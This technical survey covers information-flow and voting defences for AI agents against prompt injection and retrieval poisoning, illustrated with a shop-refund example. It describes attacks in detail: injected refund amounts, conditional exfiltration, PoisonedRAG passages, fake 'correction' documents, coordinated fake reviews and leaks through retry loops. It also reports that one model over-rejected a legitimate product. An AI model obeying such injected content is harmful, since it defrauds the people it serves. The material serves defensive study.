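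CaMeL also accounts for the conditional branch a tool call is in. Garby and colleagues describe an injected instruction to email "rich!" to an outsider if the user's bank balance exceeds a threshold. The message contains no secret, but CaMeL blocks it because the condition depends on the balance. Tracking integrity in the same way would mark the refund call as dependent on `eligible`, regardless of where the amount came from.

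Before a program runs, a type checker can enforce rules about where its data comes from. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system in which the agent writes its programs in Haskell. In the paper's example, an agent compiles a bibliography that may contain only entries from DBLP, a database of research papers. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of type `Trusted Bib`, and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create them. If the agent makes up an entry, its program fails the type check and never runs.

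The shop could similarly write a refund function that accepts only a `ListPrice`, a type that only its price lookup can create. The 500 from the email is a plain integer, so the program above would fail the check. But the type records only where the price came from, not who chose the order. If the customer had also bought a $200 mirror, a hijacked reader could select that order, and the shop would refund $200 because the amount is a genuine list price.

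### Labelling the decision separately from the amount

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, seals a piece of data only if reading it would make the agent's conversation less trusted, so the agent can still read the trusted fields of an email whose body is sealed. To learn something from the body, the agent sends the quarantined model a question and the required answer type. The answer is also sealed. The agent can pass it to a tool unread, but opening it makes the whole conversation untrusted.

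FIDES separately labels the decision to make a tool call and each of the call's arguments. The decision takes its label from the conversation, and a sealed argument keeps its own label. The general rule for consequential actions requires all of these labels to be trusted, so it blocks a call with the untrusted $500 argument even if the agent never opened that value.

In their experiments, however, Costa and colleagues applied a looser rule to the tool that sends money. This rule ignores the arguments' labels, so the agent can send a sealed amount, such as 500, if it decided to pay without reading anything untrusted. This lets an agent pay a bill whose amount is in an untrusted file, but it also lets whoever wrote the file set the amount.

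The refund agent has to read `eligible` before it can decide, which makes its conversation untrusted. Even the looser rule would then block every refund, including legitimate ones. FIDES can avoid this by recording the answer's type in its label. Types are ordered from Booleans through enums to strings, and a policy can accept decisions influenced by nothing wider than a Boolean. If the shop combined that exception with the looser rule on arguments, a false "yes" would trigger the refund and the sealed 500 would set the amount.

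The combined label records only the widest type the agent has read, so ten yes/no answers produce the same label as one. Trident instead counts every answer against its budgets.

### Rejecting the plan before it runs

SPA checks the whole plan before any tool runs. Its planner writes the plan once, from the user's request, and a program then computes the label each value would have. Each tool has a minimum trust level, which applies to all its inputs and to the conditions of any branch that contains a call to it.

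As under Denning's rule, the extracted fields keep the email's low trust level. *SPA* points out that this prevents anyone from using the quarantined model to "launder" an attacker's content. If the refund tool requires trusted inputs, the example program violates that requirement because the order and the amount are untrusted and the call depends on `eligible`. SPA rejects the plan before fetching the email, which prevents the hijack but also blocks refunds for honest customers.

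The shop could lower the refund tool's minimum, but the tool would then accept any order, any amount and any answer about eligibility. The improvements *SPA* suggests include separate requirements for each argument and a limited form of endorsement.

When the amount comes from the price list, SPA and FIDES still label it as untrusted, because the price lookup needs an order and the order came from the email. The shop's own records become useful only after something has endorsed the order.

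### Writing the endorsement into the program

LLMbda, the language that Garby and colleagues designed for agents, lets a program endorse an untrusted value, which marks it as trusted. In their example, an agent acknowledges an incoming email and uses the email's category as the subject of its reply. The function that sends email accepts only trusted subjects, but the category is untrusted because a quarantined model chose it. The program therefore converts the category to one of a few fixed tags and endorses the result. An attacker can change which tag appears but can't write the subject line.

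In the notation of the refund program, the shop could write:

```
email = get_email()
order = endorse(own_order(extract(email, "order")))
eligible = endorse(extract(email, "eligible"))
if eligible:
    refund(order, price(order))
```

Here `own_order` checks that this customer placed the order. The program must endorse `eligible` before the `if`, because LLMbda never makes a value more trusted than the branch it is in. The program no longer uses the extracted amount, so the hijacked email can't obtain $500 for the lamp. It can still obtain $30, and a reviewer can see in the code that the third line allows this.

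LLMbda comes with a computer-checked proof of noninterference for every program that doesn't endorse anything. Suppose two runs differ only in the customer's email. If both are certain to finish, each trusted result must have the same probability in both. An email may still affect whether a run finishes, for example by causing a blocked call. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the probabilities of the trusted results in the two runs, and $d(\mu)$ and $d(\nu)$ are the chances that each run doesn't finish, then

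$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu(q) - \nu(q)| \le \frac{d(\mu) + d(\nu)}{2}$$

If each run has a 10% chance of not finishing, the email can change the probability of any trusted result by at most 10 percentage points. The refund program above endorses two fields, so this theorem doesn't cover it. Garby and colleagues proved a second theorem that still holds after endorsement, but it covers only secrets. It rules out leaking another customer's address through an endorsed field, but it doesn't establish whether the shop should pay.

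The table compares what happens to the first program's $500 refund.

| System | Label on the extracted amount | What happens to the refund |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | came from the customer's email | goes through unless the refund policy restricts the amount or its source |
| ELBA | plain integer | fails the type check if the tool accepts only list prices |
| FIDES, general rule | untrusted | FIDES blocks the call |
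| FIDES, rule used in the tests | untrusted, but the rule ignores it | goes through if the policy accepts a decision based on a Boolean |
| SPA | untrusted | SPA rejects the plan before fetching the email |
| LLMbda | untrusted | stops at the refund tool unless the program endorses the fields |

### What the agent learns from a blocked call

Programs written by a model often fail at first, so agents usually show the model the error and let it try again. A blocked call also produces an error, which can reveal something about the data that caused the block. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Each attempt can reveal whether a policy blocked the program, so repeated attempts could reveal an entire secret one bit at a time. CaMeL censors its error messages to reduce this risk, but without a formal guarantee.

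SPA avoids the problem by never retrying, so the task fails if the planner makes a mistake. FIDES reports to the planner that a policy blocked the call, so the planner can try another way to finish the task.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that first tests its program on an artificial copy of the tools and data, where an error can't contain anything an attacker wrote. Once the program works, Randori runs it on the real tools. Testing first also reduces the risk of repeating an action, such as a shop paying a refund twice because its program crashed just after the first payment and was run again.

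### Caps and trusted destinations

A policy can also restrict the value itself, regardless of its label:

```
allow refund(order, amount) if
    this customer placed the order
    and the shop has not already refunded it
    and amount <= the order's price
otherwise ask an employee
```

This rule would stop the $500 refund in any of these systems, including FIDES with the looser rule from the tests. It would still let a customer with a scratched lamp ask for $10 back, but a rule that accepts only list prices would not. COBRA attaches similar limits to each branch of a plan.

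Caps work for refunds because the shop knows the most it should pay. A bank account number can't be capped, so an agent that pays invoices also needs a rule for which accounts it can pay, such as an approved list or Trident's requirement that the account come from the vendor's record.

Someone has to write and maintain these rules, a burden that CaMeL's developers list among its limitations. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. The shop has an easier task than most users because one developer can write a single refund rule that covers every customer.

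The labels can also be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. If the shop began accepting claims by chat and forgot to label the new source, every field extracted from a chat would count as trusted. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but it would block some honest claims until someone noticed the missing label.

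### Asking for approval less often

When a rule blocks an action, the system can request a person's approval instead of refusing outright. But people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. Willison mentions that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that many comparisons treat label-based systems unfairly. Researchers count the tasks a protected agent completes without any help, then compare that number with an unprotected agent that acts freely. In practice, many companies would make the unprotected agent ask before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure the share of $n$ tasks that an agent completes with at most $k$ approvals each:

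$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{number of tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals}}{n}$$

On AgentDojo, basic label tracking reduced the total number of approvals across all completed tasks by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and reduces the total further by taking the rules into account when it plans. It has access to the label on its conversation and the policy of each tool. Before opening a sealed value, it must explain why it needs the contents and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. It then decides whether to ask the user to endorse the value. If the user agrees, the agent can read the value and its conversation stays trusted.

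Suppose an email lists ten to-do items that each require a consequential action. The user has to approve all ten calls without endorsement, but can endorse the email with one approval. Compared with FIDES, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals and completed up to 9% more tasks without any. It needed no approvals on WASP, where no task requires the agent to read untrusted data before deciding what to do.

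These figures come from runs without attacks, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would approve every request in a successful run. The figures therefore measure how often the agent interrupts people, not how well people catch a bad request. Each approval also matters more when the user endorses a whole email. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the list, the user has to spot it before endorsing the email, because the agent won't ask again when it acts on that item.

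Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar option for releasing secrets because whether a release is appropriate often depends on the situation. The same concern applies to endorsing a refund email. An employee may trust the order number but not the amount or the claim of damage, and endorsing the email would endorse all three. Approving the individual refund is safer here, and it adds little work because each email leads to at most one payment.

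An employee would immediately notice a request to refund $500 for a $30 lamp, but a request to refund $30 looks normal whether or not the lamp is damaged.

### What the rules cost on AgentDojo

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues reported that no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, and that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

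Comparing each system with its rules on and off shows more clearly what the rules add. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. The other two systems were tested on all four AgentDojo environments. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, and *SPA* reports results with GPT-5.4 nano. The FIDES completion rates here are simple averages over the four environments.

| System | Tasks completed, rules off | Tasks completed, rules on | Successful attacks, rules off | Successful attacks, rules on |
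|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking only | 66.7% | 37.5% | 1 | 0 |
| FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% | 21 | 0 |
| SPA | 53.0% | 29.0% | 4 | 0 |

Without its rules, SPA withstood all but four of 949 attacks, because the planner fixed the plan before reading anything. The four successful attacks all came from one banking task. Turning on the rules stopped them but also made SPA reject about 53% of its runs, mostly because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input.

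As in the tests of typed fields, most of the attacks demanded something that isolating the planner already prevents, so these results don't show that the rules have little value. The rules are meant for attacks that isolation misses, such as a false amount in a payment the user did request. The FIDES result of zero doesn't cover that case, because the rule for sending money ignored the arguments' labels.

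The FIDES results also depend on unusually convenient labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gives a clear baseline, but a shop doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. They also excluded attacks that only change the text of a reply, such as one that makes the agent praise a particular hotel. FIDES would mark that text as untrusted but still show it to the user.

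A better model avoids some of the task failures that the rules cause. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed about 61% of tasks with its rules on, because o1 was better at using sealed values. Other failures are by design. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the rules are meant to stop an agent from making payments based on an untrusted file.

Endorsement may recover some of the lost tasks. Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. Its programs can contain endorsements, which a model writes before the agent reads any outside data. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsements, completion fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. The margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, so these differences could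 be due to chance.

No attack succeeded with either of those models, with or without endorsement. Both successful attacks were against GPT-5.2, which has no comparison without endorsement, so the results don't show whether an endorsement let the attacks through. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that too many endorsements could admit injections. For a refund program that runs on every email, the shop can have a person review each endorsement.

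### Tasks that change as the agent works

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo makes strict systems look more useful than they are. They found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. AgentDojo's data also contains few helpful instructions, so an agent can ignore every instruction it finds there and lose very little usefulness. On a real website, an agent that ignores "Please log in first" may never reach the checkout.

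AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, with 560 combinations of a task and an attack. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's.

The table gives some of the GPT-4o results. Progent checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do and updates those rules during the task. DRIFT starts with a plan and a set of limits, then uses a separate check to decide whether the agent may depart from them.

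| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here because it completed no tasks, so it was unlikely to complete an attacker's task either. Li and colleagues attribute this failure to the fixed program it writes at the start. CaMeL did little better on Trident's replanning tasks. Progent struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked nearly every useful action.

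The zero for CaMeL may partly reflect how Li and colleagues set up the test. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark of these defences, left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tasks. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, since many would otherwise stop and wait. This simplifies the comparison but removes the approvals that CaMeL relies on when a policy blocks an action.

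Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, completed 53.4% of the tasks under attack, but 9.0% of attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues consider training more practical than the strict systems they tested. That may be right for an assistant that runs errands on unfamiliar websites. The refund agent, however, has few tools and follows the same short program for every email, so it would lose much less from a fixed plan. A 9% chance of paying an attacker would also be expensive.

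### Attackers who know the rules

Narisetty and colleagues criticise how researchers have tested this group of defences. Most reported results use a fixed set of attacks that predates the defence. Researchers once tested filters and specially trained models the same way, and many appeared to stop nearly every attack. When other researchers designed attacks specifically for twelve of these earlier defences, they broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

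Rules enforced by ordinary software should be harder to bypass, because rewording an attack doesn't change whether an amount exceeds a cap. Narisetty and colleagues tested this on Progent. Its developers had reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and they had already tried some adaptive attacks. The new test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and averaged results over three runs.

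| Test | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% |
| Progent, attack written with Progent in mind | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, as Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge. They used a single handwritten attack template and didn't try automated methods that optimise the attack using the model's internals. The model was also weak enough that the standard attack failed about three-quarters of the time with no defence, so the model may have been bad at following the adaptive attack's more elaborate text.

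Narisetty and colleagues say the attacker must now "drive a consequential action while respecting the policy". In the shop, a false claim for the lamp's list price is enough. To measure how well its rules protect it, the shop would have to test them with false claims that stay within every limit and add up the money it pays out.

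## Checking extracted values against other sources

A false claim for the lamp's list price stays under every cap and keeps its untrusted label throughout. The label records that the claim came from a customer, which is also true of every honest claim, so the shop needs evidence from outside the email to tell them apart.

Researchers have the same difficulty with data poisoning, in which an attacker adds false examples to a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker makes these examples well formed, because a simple format check would remove any that weren't. Many defences therefore limit how much a few false examples can change the result, rather than trying to recognise them.

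The comparison has limits. Poisoned training data changes a model, which may then behave wrongly on many later inputs until someone retrains it. A false field in a refund form changes one decision and doesn't affect later emails unless the agent has stored the value. A training set also contains thousands of correct examples to outweigh the false ones, but a refund claim usually rests on a single email.

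### What a median can withstand

Combining sources works better when many people have reported on the same thing, such as a product's quality. Suppose nine customers review the lamp, and a separate quarantined model turns each review into a score from 0 to 10. The scores are 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 9. An attacker then changes some of the 8s to 0, either by hijacking the models that read those reviews or by replacing the reviews with false ones.

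| Scores changed from 8 to 0 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.78 | 8 |
| 1 | 6.89 | 8 |
| 4 | 4.22 | 7 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 0 |

The median is the fifth of the nine scores in order, so at least five scores are no higher than it and at least five are no lower. If no more than four scores are false, each of those groups includes an honest one, so the median stays between the lowest and highest honest scores whatever the attacker writes. With five false scores, the attacker can move the median outside that range.

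The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of false values that can push it as far as an attacker likes. For an odd number $n$ of values,

$$\text{mean: } \frac{1}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{median: } \frac{n+1}{2n}$$

Without a fixed range, one false value among nine can move the mean by any amount, while moving the median by any amount takes five. A fixed range limits the effect on the mean. If scores must fall between 0 and 10, one false score can move the mean of nine by at most about 1.1 points.

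False values can still move the median within the range of the honest values. Four false zeros lowered it from 8 to 7, so an agent that buys only products scoring at least 7.5 would no longer buy this one.

The guarantee also assumes that the sources are independent, and fake accounts violate that assumption. On a review site, an attacker usually adds reviews instead of changing existing ones. With nine honest reviews in place, eight added zeros bring the median to 7, and one person with ten accounts can bring it to 0. Jacob and colleagues, whose shopping agent uses a median, think it realistic to assume that most reviews are free of injections because an attacker is unlikely to control all of them, but the attacker needs only a majority, and a new product may have just three reviews.

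A shop can make fake reviews more expensive by counting only reviews from customers who bought the product. Posting ten false zeros would then require buying ten lamps, for $300. This deters a seller who wants to praise their own product less, because most of the money comes back to them.

### False passages in a large database

Many AI systems find facts through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program called a retriever searches a database for the few passages that best match a question, and a language model answers from those passages.

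In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds false passages to the database. One part of each passage resembles the question, so the retriever selects it, and the other part leads the model to the wrong answer. The researchers added five passages per question to a database of 2,681,468 clean ones, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time on questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Zou and colleagues distinguish the attack from training-data poisoning because it leaves the model and the retriever unchanged.

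The millions of clean passages gave little protection because the model reads only the few that the retriever selects. An attack can work even when false passages do not outnumber correct ones among those few, although *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) states otherwise. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), Xiang, Wu and colleagues put one false passage among ten, and a small open model gave the attacker's answer to 80% of the questions in one dataset and 37% in another.

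### Counting votes from separate readers

Xiang and colleagues designed a defence, RobustRAG, that works much like the median. A separate model call answers the question from each passage, and the software then combines the answers. If one of ten passages is false, it can completely control the call that reads it, but that call supplies only one of the ten answers.

For multiple-choice questions, the software counts votes, and the researchers can certify some results. This means proving that no attack of a given size could change the answer. Suppose the retriever returns $k$ passages and an attacker can insert up to $k'$ of them. The insertions push out at most the $k'$ lowest-ranked passages, so at least $k-k'$ of the originals remain. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up among those originals, the leading answer is certain to win when

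$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

If an attacker inserts one of ten passages, a 6–3 lead among the other nine is safe, because the attacker can only narrow it to 6–4. If the attacker inserts three, a 5–2 lead among the other seven is not safe, because the attacker can force a 5–5 tie.

Free-text answers are harder to count because two readers may word the same answer differently. One version of RobustRAG counts the keywords in each answer and gives the common ones to a model, which writes the final answer. Another adds up the readers' probabilities for each next token. The table shows the results for two small models, with one false passage in ten.

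| Questions | Correct with no attack | Certified correct under any attack |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 53–62% | 26–36% |

The certified rate is about 88% of the ordinary rate for multiple choice, but only 43% to 68% of it for short answers. This favours typed fields, because when every reader has to choose from the same list, a program can count the votes exactly without another model to interpret them.

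RobustRAG held the success rate of actual attacks on short-answer questions to 15% or less, compared with as much as 97% without it. Its certificates describe performance on a test set. Computing one requires clean passages and the correct answer, so a shop couldn't use the method to certify a new answer.

When five of the ten passages are false, no answer can be certified. The limit can be lower in practice, because a passage that doesn't address the question adds no useful vote. If only three of the honest passages contain the answer, three false ones can match them. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) adds that the usual guarantees from majority voting apply to a single decision, while a retriever normally has to select several documents.

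### Later defences and a false correction

Later systems try to remove false documents before the model writes its answer. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, object that RobustRAG loses information when it reduces answers to keywords or probabilities. Like RobustRAG, their system gets a separate answer from each document. It then checks every pair of answers for contradictions and keeps the largest set of documents that agree. It breaks ties in favour of documents that rank higher in the search results, because high ranks are harder for an attacker to reach. If the contradiction check makes no mistakes and most of the documents are honest, the system keeps exactly the honest ones. If the check can make mistakes, the proof covers attacks on up to a fifth of the documents.

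*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small groups of passages. It needs more than half of all possible groups to be free of false passages. For $K$ passages, $\varepsilon$ of them false, in groups of $n$, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

Comparing passages in pairs requires a larger honest majority than scoring each one separately. Ten passages form 45 pairs. Two false passages leave 28 clean pairs, which is more than half, but three leave only 21. The median of ten separate scores would stay within the range of the honest scores even if four were false. Tan and colleagues report an attack success rate of 1% and an accuracy of 71% on one dataset when a fifth of the passages are poisoned.

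Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, extend the median itself to documents. A separate model represents each document's effect on the question as a list of numbers, $z_i$. The software then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$c = \arg\min_x \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert x - z_i \rVert$$

It scores each document by its distance from that point and from its nearest neighbours, and drops the outliers. The method comes from research on training a model across many computers when some of them send false updates. With one false document in ten, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time, compared with up to 40% against RobustRAG in the same tests. With about four false documents in ten, the system began to give the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. The proof also assumes that false documents are far from honest ones, and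 Quan and colleagues acknowledge that some may not be.

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) reports that one filter cut attack success from 99% to 18% with ten false passages for every honest one. Counting votes couldn't achieve that when most passages are false. The filter relies partly on word frequencies, so it probably benefits from similarities among passages by the same attacker.

An attacker may need only one document if it gives a reason to disbelieve the others. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, wrote documents that present the true answer as the established one and then report an official correction. With one such document in the database, a small open model endorsed the false answer on 82% of the questions in two datasets and 40% in a third. A defence that also uses the model's own knowledge lowered those rates to 30% and 46% in the first two datasets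 and 21% in the third.

Separate readers would limit a false correction to one vote, but they would also limit a true one. If the lamp's manufacturer recalls it, the recall notice may be the only up-to-date page among ten. For facts that change, an agent needs to know which source has the authority to change them, and it can't learn that by counting how many sources agree.

### Coordinated pages and search agents

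In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called "Apollo-9" and posted fake reviews and rankings of it across the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations, as Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured this weakness in 13 models by replacing one to three of ten search results with pages promoting a chosen product or service. The overall attack success rate ranged from 0.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. Instructions hidden in a page succeeded only 0.3% of the time on average. False evidence succeeded much more often, averaging 14.2% for one page posing as an institution, 24.8% for three apparently independent pages, and 37.2% for three pages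 that cited one another.

On Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one supporting page, 55% with two different pages, and 77% with three. Repeating a single institutional page up to three times made almost no difference. Repetition apparently influenced the model mainly when it was disguised as agreement between sources.

Three dishonest pages out of ten can form the largest group if they agree, because honest pages often recommend different products. RobustRAG's certificate has the same weakness because it depends on honest sources agreeing with one another. They are more likely to agree on a lamp's voltage than on which lamp is best.

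A model can also reject too much. In a separate test with no attack, Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a real agent software product, in 8 of 10 cases.

Bi and colleagues tested newer models with invented brands, running each test with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned the agent about manipulation. Some false pages only asserted that the brand was good, while others added ratings, certificates and user feedback that seemed to support the claim. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent saw a false page and then recommended the brand, even weakly.

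| Model | Bare claim | Claim with apparent support | Bare claim, with warning | Apparent support, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 18.8% |

Across all ten models tested, the warning raised the share of runs with a successful independent check from about 2% to 17%. That share was the same for both kinds of page, but the warned agents judged the evidence less well when the claim had apparent support, recommending the brand in 38.6% of runs, compared with 28.6% otherwise.

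Typed fields wouldn't solve this problem and could make it worse. Each false page would produce a high rating in the correct format, and the privileged agent wouldn't see the wording or web address that might give it away. The software that fetches the pages has their addresses, so it can partly make up for this by counting several pages from one site as a single source. Chen and colleagues recommend tracking where evidence comes from and checking whether sources are independent. Having more models read the same pages wouldn't help much, because it adds no new source and models tend to make the same mistakes.

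### Looking up the value in a trusted record

One record is enough to check an extracted value if the attacker can't write to that record. The shop recorded the lamp's order total when the customer paid, and nothing in a later email can change it. The shop looks up the total by exact order number, so an attacker can't plant a better match the way Zou and colleagues did with passages that resembled the question.

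| Claim in the email | Record to check | What the record settles | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| the order was the lamp | the customer's orders | this customer bought the lamp | whether the complaint is really about the lamp |
| the shop owes $30 | the order total | the customer paid $30 | whether the shop owes anything |
| the lamp never came | the courier's tracking | whether the courier logged a delivery | whether the customer got the parcel |
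| the wrong item came | the warehouse's packing scan | which product the packer scanned | whether that product went into the box |
| the lamp arrived damaged | none | nothing | whether it was damaged |

The order total is a better check on the refund amount than the price list. If the customer bought the lamp on sale for $24, a check against the price list would still allow a $30 refund.

As the table shows, lookup works for things the shop or a trusted partner recorded for its own purposes, such as identifiers, prices, dates and past payments. It doesn't work for events that nobody trustworthy observed, for a customer's reasons, or for opinions. The shop's best check on a product rating may be to compare it with other ratings.

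The "eligible" field combines facts in the shop's records with the customer's own account. The shop's code can use the records to check whether the customer is within the return period and whether the shop has already refunded the lamp, so the quarantined model only has to report what the customer says happened. A value of "customer reports damage" makes it easier to see what remains unchecked than "eligible: yes", which looks like a finding.

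The shop also has to check who can write to each record. Customers can usually edit their own delivery address, and an agent may have copied a customer's claims into the account notes. Zou and colleagues point out that an insider could plant false passages in a company's private database. A lookup in any of these places may return the attacker's claim.

A hijacked reader can still name a more expensive order, such as the mirror's, even if the record is perfect. The shop can prevent this by having customers log in to its website and select the order themselves. Hidden text in an email could then no longer affect which order is selected, though a customer could still lie about which item broke.

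For damage, the shop has to create the missing evidence by having an employee inspect the returned lamp, which produces a record that the customer can't write. A photograph from the customer isn't enough, because the customer controls it as fully as the email. The inspection shows only that the lamp is broken now, not that it arrived that way. Postage and the employee's time could easily cost more than a $30 lamp is worth, but the inspection is more likely to pay for itself with the $200 mirror.
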